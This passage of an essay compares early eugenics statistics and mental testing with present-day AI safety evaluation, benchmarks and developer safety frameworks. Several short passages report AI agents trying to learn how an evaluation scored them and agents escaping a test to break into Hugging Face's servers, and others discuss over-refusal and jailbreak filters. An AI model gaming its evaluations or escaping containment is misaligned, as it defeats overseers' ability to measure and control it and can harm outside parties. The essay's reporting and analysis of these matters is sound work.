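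Better evidence was possible at the time. In 1927 Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes gave a standardised test to Jewish and non-Jewish children who attended the same schools and came from similar social classes. The Jewish children did better in many of the comparisons. Some of the age groups were small, but the design avoided the main faults of Pearson and Moul's study. Critics had noticed several of these faults before Pearson and Moul published, because Pearson had described the work in a 1922 talk. One letter to *The Jewish Chronicle* said that the sample was too local, and another said that intelligence scales were unreliable for children who did not speak English at home.

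These three studies are famous partly because people objected to them, so they can't show how often Pearson's standards slipped in the rest of his work.

### Breweries, field trials and significance tests

In Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, the mathematician Aubrey Clayton blames significance testing as well as the men who developed it. He argues that Galton, Pearson and Fisher refined it "specifically to articulate evolutionary and eugenicist arguments". Researchers use a significance test to check whether chance alone could easily explain a difference. Clayton says this suited eugenicists, who needed to show only that groups differed, not by how much or why.

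The method's history only partly fits this account. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot calculated that chance could hardly explain why more boys than girls had been christened in London for 82 years in a row. Pearson's 1900 paper on the chi-square test included dice throws among its examples. Clayton's article itself traces Pearson's interest in the problem to Weldon's crabs, but also says he used an uneven distribution of old German skulls to argue that two races had lived in the area.

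Another of the main tests came from brewing. William Gosset worked for Guinness in Dublin, where he had to judge barley and beer from a handful of samples, but the existing methods needed large ones. He studied in Pearson's laboratory in 1906 and 1907, and in 1908 published what became the *t*-test under the name "Student". Gosset had already anticipated Rudner's argument by about half a century. He told Pearson in 1905 that the certainty a brewery needs depends on the money to be gained by acting on an experiment, compared with the cost of the new method and of further experiments.

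Fisher extended Gosset's work while at Rothamsted, where he had to decide whether a fertiliser had increased a crop's yield or the plot had better soil. In his 1925 textbook, he proposed a *p*-value of 0.05 as a convenient threshold. Farming and industry also helped the methods spread. The Royal Statistical Society set up an Industrial and Agricultural Research Section in 1933, and according to Aldrich, promoting statistics in these fields meant encouraging mathematical methods.

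This history doesn't divide neatly into eugenic and agricultural parts, because Fisher was a eugenicist throughout and Gosset studied in Pearson's laboratory. But Clayton's stronger claim, that eugenics caused the faults of significance tests, does not fit Pearson's own arguments very well. Pearson argued against environmental reform from the size of correlations, 0.5 against 0.03. He also dismissed the literacy test for immigrants because the relationship was small, even though he thought it was probably real. Critics of significance testing have a good case that it encourages people to ask whether an effect exists and forget to ask how large it is, but people with no interest in eugenics can make that mistake just as easily.

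### No failures in 300 trials

AI evaluators face Gosset's question when a safety test finds no failures. Suppose a model is tested 300 times and none of its answers count as harmful under the scorer's cut-off. If the trials are independent and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
| --- | --- |
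| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which 300 trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. The test therefore gives good evidence against a failure rate of 2% but hardly any against a rate of 0.1%.

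Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on the use. With that bound on rude replies, a shop whose chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day can expect at most about ten a day and may accept that. But 1% is far too high if the failure is a workable recipe for a nerve agent, because at that rate someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. An evaluator who wants an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

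Jeffrey's advice works well here. An evaluator can publish "no failures in 300 trials, upper bound 1%" and let the shop and the government reach different decisions. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten attempts at each of 30 prompts are not 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. Criminals choose prompts to get past the safeguards, so their success rate may be much higher than the rate in the test. Someone has to judge how closely the test meets these conditions, and no formula for the upper bound includes that judgement.

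The bound also doesn't measure how the failures are distributed among users. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. If all the failures happen to the 5% of users who write in a particular language, those users face a failure rate of 10%, even though the overall rate of 0.5% might look acceptable.

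### Harmless refusals and harmful answers

A developer can prevent nearly all harmful answers by making a model refuse nearly everything. XSTest, a benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, tests for excessive refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Refusing such a question is the opposite error to explaining how to make a bomb.

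Suppose a model receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and its developer can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 20 | 50 |
| Strict | 5 | 500 |

The strict setting prevents 15 harmful answers but causes 450 more unnecessary refusals, or 30 for each harmful answer prevented. It is therefore better only if a harmful answer is more than 30 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. A harmful answer about nerve agents surely is, but one about picking locks may not be, since most people who ask are locked out or curious, and the answer is easy to find elsewhere. A developer can use a different setting for each subject, but every setting implies a judgment about how many unnecessary refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

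Better technology can block more harmful requests for each harmless one it refuses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check both what users ask and what the model writes. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic still had to decide whether this protection was worth 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, some of them probably to biology students and nurses.

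### Who has to prove that a model is safe

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they require when a model reaches a threshold. The wording of a threshold can shift the burden of proof. If safeguards apply only once tests show that a model can help make a biological weapon, an inconclusive test leads to fewer safeguards than if they apply unless tests show that it cannot.

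Two decisions in 2025 followed the second approach. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. In Rudner's terms, both companies judged that adding unnecessary safeguards would be a less serious mistake than leaving out necessary ones.

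A safety case puts more of the burden on the developer. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms. A developer might argue that its model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working as models become more capable. The second requires evidence about the safeguards, and the zero-failure calculation applies to them. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical thresholds.

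Developers can also move the burden back. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, requires regular risk reports on the dangers, the company's safeguards and its view of the overall risk. But it weakened an earlier promise to hold models back if safeguards were not ready, partly because competitors might go ahead anyway. That may be a good reason not to wait, but it isn't evidence that a model is safe.

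The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, asks developers to define acceptable risk in advance and to go ahead only if a model meets that definition. Setting the standard first makes it harder to do what Pearson and Moul did with literacy, when they replaced one reason for exclusion with another after seeing the result. But the code leaves much of the definition to the developer, so a company that bears the whole burden of proof can still make it easy to meet by setting a generous limit.

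## How scores are used, and who is able to check them

In the early twentieth century, officials used mental test scores to turn away immigrants, sterilise patients and choose children's schools. The people they tested could rarely challenge the results. Some statisticians could, but they often had to find a journal that their opponents did not run.

### Goddard's tests at Ellis Island

In 1913 several of Goddard's staff spent two and a half months at Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour. According to The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), government doctors first took out everyone they recognised as mentally defective, and the psychologists then took out the obviously intelligent. From the remaining "average immigrants", the psychologists tested 50 Italians, 45 Russians, 35 Jews and 22 Hungarians, mostly through interpreters.

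In the first group Goddard analysed, 25 of 30 people (83%) scored as feeble-minded on Binet's scale. (The Survey calls them Russians, but 30 is the size of the Jewish group without its five young children.) Goddard found this hard to believe and sensibly tried to measure the immigrants against their own group. He built an easier scale from the questions that 75% of them had passed, but more than 40% of the Jewish immigrants still failed. He then worried that the new scale was too lenient for future American citizens. One of the questions he had dropped asked for definitions of common objects. Most of the immigrants defined them only by their use, for example by saying that a table is "something to eat on". That seems a reasonable answer to give a stranger through an interpreter.

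Two years later Goddard's staff looked for 50 of the immigrants. They found two and heard of three more, all apparently doing well. Goddard said, fairly, that so few cases could not contradict his results, but he had been willing to draw a conclusion from 30 cases.

Goddard concluded that the immigrants he tested were "of surprisingly low intelligence", but he did not claim that his percentages applied to immigrants in general. Later writers often dropped this qualification. For example, a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, reports that an expert of the time considered 87% of "the Russians" feeble-minded.

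The Survey reported that the experiment helped persuade the government doctors. Deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914, compared with the five years before. We cannot tell from these percentages how many of the deportations were due to Goddard, because the doctors were also developing their own tests. One of them, Howard Knox, thought Binet's questions unsuitable for immigrants and designed puzzles that needed little or no language.

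### Did test scores lead to the 1924 Immigration Act?

The Immigration Act of 1924 based each country's quota on the 1890 census, which was taken before most of the immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived. Science for the People's *A History of Eugenics in the Class Struggle* calls the law perhaps the key triumph of the eugenics movement, and many accounts give the intelligence testers much of the credit or blame. The timing is consistent with this, since Brigham's book, which he later withdrew, had come out the year before. Harry Laughlin, who ran a eugenics office in New York State, advised the House immigration committee. During his testimony, *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*, a congressman asked him how literacy tests differed from mental tests and how each might apply to immigration.

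The psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein went through the legislative record in 1983 and found very little about test scores. Econlib (2011) quotes their main findings:

- The Act does not mention intelligence tests.
- Immigrants' scores came up briefly in committee hearings, where members mostly ignored or criticised them.
- They came up once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, where they met further criticism and nobody defended them.
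- Congress did not call Goddard, Terman or Yerkes to testify, or put their writings in the record.

Herrnstein was a prominent defender of IQ research and so had an interest in clearing the testers, but anyone can check the record. Congress had also imposed a literacy test in 1917 and the first quotas in 1921, before Brigham published. This is strong evidence that test scores did not lead Congress to pass the Act. It is weaker evidence about the influence of eugenics, because Laughlin relied mainly on counts of immigrants in prisons, asylums and similar institutions rather than test scores. Legislators could also have read about the tests in magazines without mentioning them in a speech. Most likely, the Act would have passed anyway, and some of its supporters used the scores as a scientific-sounding reason for something they already wanted.

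### Carrie Buck

Test scores had a more direct role in sterilisation. Science for the People counts 24 states that passed sterilisation laws. Virginia passed one in 1924, and the state's colony for "epileptics and feebleminded" chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old patient, for a test case of the law.

Buck had scored a mental age of nine on the Stanford-Binet, and her mother just under eight. A social worker testified that Buck's baby, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". Laughlin, who had never met the family, stated in writing that the condition was hereditary. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", although Buck's score made her a "moron", not an "imbecile", even on Goddard's labels.

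There was good evidence against the colony's case. Buck had made normal progress at school until her foster parents took her out to do housework, but her lawyer, a former member of the colony's board, called no witnesses. Her daughter later made the honour roll at school, before dying at eight. The colony sterilised Buck a few months after the judgment. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under similar laws.

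### Selection at eleven

In England, the Education Act of 1944 made secondary schooling free, and most local authorities used an examination at age ten or eleven to choose each child's school. It usually covered intelligence, English and arithmetic. Children with high marks went to grammar schools, which prepared pupils for university and the professions. Most of the others went to secondary modern schools and left at fifteen.

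Godfrey Thomson, the critic of *g*, produced many of the tests. He started in 1921, when Northumberland wanted to find able children in villages whose schools entered nobody for scholarships. The best argument for such tests is that they can find children like these, and some evidence supports it. The sociologists Jean Floud and A. H. Halsey found in 1957 that the share of grammar school places going to working-class children fell after part of Hertfordshire stopped using an intelligence test. Teachers' reports and attainment tests had favoured middle-class children even more than the intelligence test did.

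The cut-off depended on how many grammar schools an area had. Some authorities had places for about 10% of children and others for more than 40%. If both selected by IQ alone, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the cut-off would be 119 in the first and 104 in the second. A child with an IQ of 110 would therefore fail in the first area and pass in the second. Britain's National Foundation for Educational Research estimated in 1957 that even good selection methods sent roughly one child in ten to the wrong kind of school.

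### How sorting children creates differences

Suppose two children would both average 110 if they took many tests, but on the day one scores 112 and the other 108. The cut-off is 110. The first goes to a grammar school, which raises her average by five points. The second goes to a school with fewer qualified teachers and no examination classes, and his average falls by five. When a researcher tests them again at fifteen, they score 115 and 105.

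The gap at fifteen is entirely due to their schools, yet it will count as evidence that the examination was a good guide to ability in a study that correlates scores at eleven with success at fifteen. Schools don't cause every later difference, since children who passed could usually already read better at eleven. To separate the two causes, researchers can compare children just above the cut-off with children just below it. These children were nearly alike at eleven, so a large difference at fifteen would mostly be due to the schools.

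Rethinking Schools' *An Untold Story of Resistance* describes the same process in the United States. Schools put Black children with low IQ scores into low tracks or separate vocational schools, where they got fewer resources and easier lessons. Many then did badly, which white teachers often took as confirmation of the "low mental level" of the race.

A decision can also remove the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. Goddard's staff traced a few of the immigrants who had entered the country and found them doing well, but they could not find out how the people the doctors deported would have done in New York. Officials may later hear that they wrongly admitted someone, but they almost never hear that they wrongly rejected someone, so the errors they learn about will tend to make the test look too lenient.

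### Galton's money and Pearson's journals

Researchers who wanted to challenge results about heredity needed time, data and somewhere to publish. In Britain, Pearson had more of all three than almost anyone else in the field.

Much of the money came from Galton. A 1911 newspaper report, Papers Past's *A Professor of Eugenics*, put his bequest at £65,000. Cain's *Eugenics Money at UCL from Francis Galton* prints the clause of Galton's will that founded the chair of eugenics. It required the professor to collect material on eugenics, draw conclusions from it, and run an office that would "urge the conclusions as to social conduct" that followed from the laws of inheritance. Pearson, Galton's choice for the post, had drafted a statement of its duties in 1906. The will did not dictate results, so a professor who found that heredity mattered little could have kept the job, but he would probably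 have had little to urge, and nobody endowed a rival chair to study housing and wages.

Pearson also controlled several places to publish. He helped found *Biometrika* in 1901 and edited it for 35 years. Aldrich (2013), in *Karl Pearson's Biometrika*, counts more than 200 contributions by Pearson. From 1910 to 1923 he ran a series of twelve pamphlets called *Questions of the Day and of the Fray*, ten of which he wrote himself. Cain says he used the series to rebuke opponents and defend his laboratory.

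In 1925 Pearson started the *Annals of Eugenics*, which he edited until 1933, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Annals of Human Genetics*. The study of Jewish immigrant children appeared in its first volume. Pearson co-wrote the study, edited the journal, and directed the laboratory that had collected the data and published the journal. The study had no comparison group, and an outside editor might have asked why.

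Pearson was more open with data than this suggests. He usually printed full tables of counts in his papers, and his critics relied on them. Yule could divide Pearson's eye colours in 16 ways only because Pearson had published all eight shades. Delzell and Poliak could recalculate Pearson's results on literacy almost ninety years later for the same reason.

### Fisher's rejected papers

In May 1916 *Biometrika* published a paper by Kirstine Smith, a Danish statistician in Pearson's laboratory. She suggested fitting a curve to grouped data by choosing the parameter values that minimize chi-square. Fisher, then a 26-year-old schoolteacher, sent Pearson a one-page note objecting that chi-square depends on how one groups the data.

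For example, suppose 60 throws of a die give 14 ones, 6 twos, 10 threes, 10 fours, 14 fives and 6 sixes, where a fair die would give about 10 of each. Chi-square is the sum of the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, which here is 6.4. If we group ones with twos, threes with fours, and fives with sixes, each pair has exactly the expected 20 throws, and chi-square is zero.

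Stigler (2005) prints Pearson's reply in *Fisher in 1921*. Pearson said that the effect of grouping was well known and did not affect Smith's argument, which compared methods on data already grouped. He also asked Fisher to justify his method of choosing the values under which the observed data would be most probable. Pearson had once used that method but now doubted its logic. He offered to consider a defence of it, but said printing the note as it stood would lead to "a quarrel among contributors".

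Stigler considers this a model of good editing. Fisher had no adequate answer in 1916, and Stigler argues that the challenge led to Fisher's 1922 paper on the foundations of statistics. The letter reads as honest and helpful, but Pearson was judging a criticism of work from his own laboratory. In 1918 he told Fisher that he had to keep *Biometrika* "free from controversy", though it had printed Pearson and Heron's long attack on Yule in 1913.

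Pearson rejected another paper by Fisher in August 1920. In it, according to Aldrich (2019) in *The Statistician and "the Stats"*, Fisher complained that Pearson's group had misrepresented his method in a *Biometrika* study. Fisher never submitted anything to the journal again. Leonard Darwin, president of the Eugenics Education Society, helped him look for another journal, and the paper came out in *Metron*, a new journal edited by the Italian statistician and eugenicist Corrado Gini. Pearson's control of *Biometrika* thus shut out a fellow eugenicist, as well as protecting eugenics from its opponents.

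A third dispute, over Pearson's chi-square test, had practical consequences. The test's *p*-value depends on how many counts in a table are free to vary. In a table of four counts with fixed row and column totals, one count determines the other three, so Fisher said that only one was free. Pearson's rule treated three as free. With a chi-square of 4, Fisher's rule gives a *p*-value of 0.046 and Pearson's gives 0.26, so researchers who followed Pearson would often have dismissed a real association as chance.

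In 1922 the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published Fisher's argument, which was correct. Pearson wrote that Fisher had "done no service to the science of statistics". The journal rejected Fisher's second paper on the subject. He suspected that the editors had "bolted for cover", and he resigned from the society. Aldrich could not find the society's file on the paper, so the reason for the rejection is unknown.

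### What critics could still publish

Pearson could keep critics out of his own journals but not out of print.

| Year | Critic | Subject | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1906 | Yule | Pearson's methods for traits sorted into classes | *Proceedings of the Royal Society* |
| 1910 | Keynes | Parents who drink | *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* |
| 1912 | Yule | Coefficients of association | *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* |
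| 1921 | Fisher | *Biometrika*'s account of his method | *Metron* |
| 1922 | Lippmann | The Army tests | *The New Republic* |

Pearson tried to influence some of these outlets too. In a 1905 referee's report, he complained to the Royal Society that Yule's papers misrepresented him, asked for a right of reply, and said that controversy should stay out of its *Proceedings*. The society published both papers anyway. Fisher could also reach readers through his 1925 textbook and the *Proceedings of the Cambridge Philosophical Society*, which published seven of his papers in the 1920s and 1930s.

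Keynes and Yule taught at Cambridge, and Darwin's son wrote letters on Fisher's behalf. *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?* (Hu, 2025) describes a critic with fewer advantages, a Philadelphia prison doctor named M. V. Ball. In 1894 Ball argued in a medical weekly that poverty and living conditions caused the high death rates of Black prisoners, and that researchers should compare people of the same class. The statistician Frederick Hoffman replied that the racial differences were "physical and permanent". Two years later the American Economic Association published Hoffman's 329-page book on the subject.

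Hu does not think better access to journals would have been enough for Ball. Most of Hoffman's readers already believed in inborn racial differences, so his reading of the figures seemed more scientific to them. That seems right, so publishing a criticism is only the first step. But Ball's letters did leave a record that later readers could use.

### What happens when a benchmark becomes a target

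AI developers run benchmarks throughout training and keep the changes that raise the scores, so benchmarks help decide what they build. Good results also bring customers, investment and citations. Eriksson and colleagues' review of about 110 critical studies, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The review also notes that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

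Developers who try to raise their score on a benchmark of real software bugs may build better programming tools. But there are usually easier ways to raise a score than improving the ability behind it. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, a problem usually called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, measured how training on data from Chatbot Arena affects a model's performance on Arena questions. Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained versions of one small model on different mixtures of data and compared each with the same rival, using a test made from Arena questions. The version trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the version that got 70% of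 its training data from the Arena won 49.9%. Adding Arena data did not improve scores on a general knowledge exam.

Training on Arena questions had therefore doubled the win rate without making the model more knowledgeable. Some of the gain may have been real, because a model trained on users' questions may answer them better. But a buyer who took the Arena ranking as a measure of general ability would have been misled.

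Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, lost meaning in another way. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble its problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A model could therefore gain a few points by remembering the expected answers to problems that a good programmer would fail.

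Models themselves may come to aim for high scores. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents had tried to find out how an evaluation scored them.

### Choosing which results to show

Developers do much of the testing of their own models. They have good reason to do this, since they can test a model before anyone else has it and fix the problems they find. But they also choose which results to publish.

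Leaderboards run by outsiders do not entirely solve this. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. If 27 versions are equally good and luck gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level. A developer that publishes only that rating gains about 20 points without having a better model.

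In this example the advantage would shrink after release, as new votes came in. The Arena's operators also disputed the paper's estimate of the effect, and said that any developer could test versions privately. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

Meta's final choice is harder to defend, because the version of Llama 4 that reached second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The public version came 32nd when the Arena tested it. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

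Benchmarks also cost money to make, and the developers have most of it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI reported that o3 could solve more than 25% of them. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it the following April.

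The gap is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and the set of problems had changed between the tests. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the benchmark might not have existed without its money. The real fault was the secrecy, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems and the readers who saw the score could not take the funding into account. Branford and Kraft go further and call benchmarks a tool of power that rich institutions readily use for their own ends. Two well-documented cases can't show how common this is, and Branford and Kraft concede that widespread deliberate misconduct would be hard to prove.

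If an outside evaluator publishes its test questions, developers can train on them, but if it keeps them secret, the public can't check them. Pearson's critics did not have this problem, because printing his tables didn't change the heights he had measured. One compromise is for an independent body to hold the questions, publish a sample and the scoring rules, and let auditors read the models' full answers. The evaluator would still need the developer's permission to test a model before its release.

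### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute arose over what a developer's staff may tell outside evaluators. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says the reported reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

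*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the three researchers had done.

The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid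 to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect some information, such as security flaws that an attacker could use, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an investigation. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to judge between the two accounts. The claim about frightened colleagues comes from the three people OpenAI dismissed, though they knew those colleagues well. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably share less.

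## Did eugenics shape the methods themselves, and does the comparison with AI hold?

Outside checks can catch a wrong number, but checkers usually rely on the same formulas as the original researchers. Yule, for example, attacked Pearson's correlations with correlations of his own. If eugenics had shaped the formulas as well as the conclusions, some of its assumptions might have survived every recalculation.

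The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who linked the tetrachoric correlation to eugenics, argued in his thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, and in a 1981 book, *Statistics in Britain*, that eugenics did a great deal to establish statistics as a field. That is hard to dispute, since Galton's will paid for a chair and the Eugenics Education Society paid Fisher while he wrote some of his early papers. MacKenzie also made the bolder claim that "eugenics did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content".

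The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, a former student of Fisher's, reviewed MacKenzie's book for the *London Review of Books*, praising its research but calling its theory unnecessary. He argued that everyone's background shapes what they find interesting, so saying that Galton's did explains little. MacKenzie's claim is easier to test if we ask whether someone with other aims would have arrived at the same formula, or had any use for it.

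### Galton's heights

Astronomers who measured a star's position many times wanted to get rid of the scatter, because it obscured the true position. Galton wrote that the differences astronomers treated as errors "were the very things I wanted to preserve and to know about". This is MacKenzie's best evidence that eugenics shaped the methods, because someone who hopes to breed from the ablest people needs to know how much people differ and how much of the difference their children will inherit.

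In 1886 Galton published the heights of 928 adult children and their parents. He scaled up the women's heights to match the men's and averaged each couple into a "mid-parent". When the mid-parent was 3 inches above the average height, the children were only about 2 inches above it. He called this regression. Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, explains that regression hindered Galton's eugenic plans, because the children of exceptional couples would be less exceptional than their parents. Galton at first thought this happened because the children also inherited traits from remote ancestors, who were more ordinary.

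Then he read the table in the other direction. Children who were 3 inches above average had mid-parents only about 1 inch above it. A child's height cannot affect its parents' heights, so inheritance from ancestors was not a good explanation for this. He found the same pattern within individuals. Very tall people had long fingers, but their fingers were less exceptional than their height. Regression happens whenever two measurements are imperfectly related, whatever the cause of the relationship.

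The two slopes, 2/3 and 1/3, differ because averaging two parents makes mid-parents vary less than children do. If we measure each height in units of its own spread, the slope is the same in both directions:

*r* = √(2/3 × 1/3) = 0.47

Galton's interest in eugenics helped lead him to the question that the correlation coefficient answers. But the answer went against his own theory of heredity, and anyone with the same data would have had to accept it.

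Galton's interests do help explain the timing. The French scientist Auguste Bravais had written down much of the necessary mathematics in 1846, but he was studying errors in fixing the position of a point and had no reason to turn it into a measure of how strongly two traits go together. Someone with no interest in eugenics could still have had a reason to develop such a measure, because Darwin's theory made variation worth studying. Pearson's friend Weldon soon applied Galton's methods to shrimps and crabs, with no eugenic aim.

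Clayton goes further than MacKenzie, arguing that people easily mistake correlation for causation because the inventors of correlation designed it that way, so that they could recommend eugenic policies while appearing only to report data. He gives good evidence of how they used correlation. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher found that women's family sizes correlated with those of their mothers and grandmothers, and called this "unequivocal confirmation" that the resemblance was inherited. Daughters might also copy their mothers, but Fisher guessed that as many would react against them. In the 1950s, as a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, Fisher objected that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer did not prove that smoking was the cause.

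Fisher was right that correlation alone proved neither claim, but he applied this rule when it suited him. His selective use of it is evidence about his judgement, but much weaker evidence that anyone designed the coefficient to mislead, since Galton turned to correlation after his causal explanation had failed.

### Pearson's two laboratories

Magnello gives the fullest defence of Pearson. She notes that his Eugenics Laboratory and Biometric Laboratory had separate rooms, accounts and journals, and stresses that the Eugenics Laboratory mostly used different methods. Its staff collected more than 500 family pedigrees in about two years, covering conditions from haemophilia to insanity as well as traits such as "legal ability". They also borrowed methods from life insurance. One study compared deaths among tuberculosis patients with those expected in the general population, and found about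 four times as many deaths as expected among patients treated at an early stage.

Pearson had warned Galton that his own biometric methods were a poor fit for the work. After a year as director, he offered to hand the post over to someone else, and said that if both eugenics and biometry closed down, he would turn to astronomy with all his energy.

The dates also support Magnello's account. Pearson was cautious about Galton's main book on heredity when it appeared in 1889. He met Weldon in 1891, and Weldon introduced him to Galton in 1894, when Pearson was already working on the crabs. Clayton quotes Pearson recalling in 1934 that Galton had shown him a category "broader than causation". Magnello treats such late tributes as an old man's reinterpretation, and she is probably right to trust the earlier letters more. Clayton also wrongly writes that the Galton chair was Pearson's only academic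 post at University College London. Pearson had already been professor of applied mathematics there for 27 years.

Her evidence on methods is less convincing. She calls the overlap between the laboratories practically negligible, but her own list of what the Eugenics Laboratory borrowed includes the standard deviation, the correlation coefficient and the chi-square test. Those are most of the methods people remember Pearson for. The Biometric Laboratory also lent the Eugenics Laboratory rooms and instruments, and helped train its staff. In 1925 Pearson told an American colleague that the new *Annals of Eugenics* would "be run on biometric lines".

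This suggests that Pearson developed most of his statistics for problems in evolution and then used them for eugenics. If so, MacKenzie was right that the two fields became hard to separate in practice, but wrong insofar as he traced the chi-square test or curve fitting to eugenics.

### Fisher's division of variance

Fisher's 1918 paper on the correlation between relatives is a harder case. Followers of Gregor Mendel studied traits that came in distinct types, such as round and wrinkled peas, while Pearson's school studied traits that varied continuously, such as height. Many people thought the two approaches were incompatible. Fisher showed that if many genes each have a small effect, Mendel's rules produce continuous variation and the correlations Pearson had found.

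He did this by working with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. When independent causes affect a trait, their variances add up, so we can ask what share of the total comes from each. A parent passes on half of its genes, so the correlation between parent and child includes half the share of variance due to genes whose effects add up, as does the correlation between siblings.

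Some genes show dominance, meaning that one copy masks the other. A parent passes on only one copy, so the variance due to dominance does not make parent and child more alike. Siblings receive the same pair of copies one time in four, so a quarter of this variance counts towards their correlation. Dominance can therefore explain why siblings resemble each other slightly more than parents and children do.

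Growing up in the same home can also make relatives alike. The table shows three invented explanations of the same two correlations. All three leave out Fisher's allowance for tall people marrying each other.

| | No shared surroundings | Siblings share surroundings | Parents and children share them too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genes whose effects add up | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Dominance | 16% | 0% | 0% |
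| Environment | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Parent–child correlation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sibling correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In the second column, shared surroundings add 0.04 to the siblings' correlation. In the third, they add 0.14 for siblings and 0.10 for parents and children. We cannot tell from the correlations which column is right. Fisher's interpretation was close to the first column, and he concluded that causes other than heredity probably accounted for less than 5% of the variation in measurements such as height.

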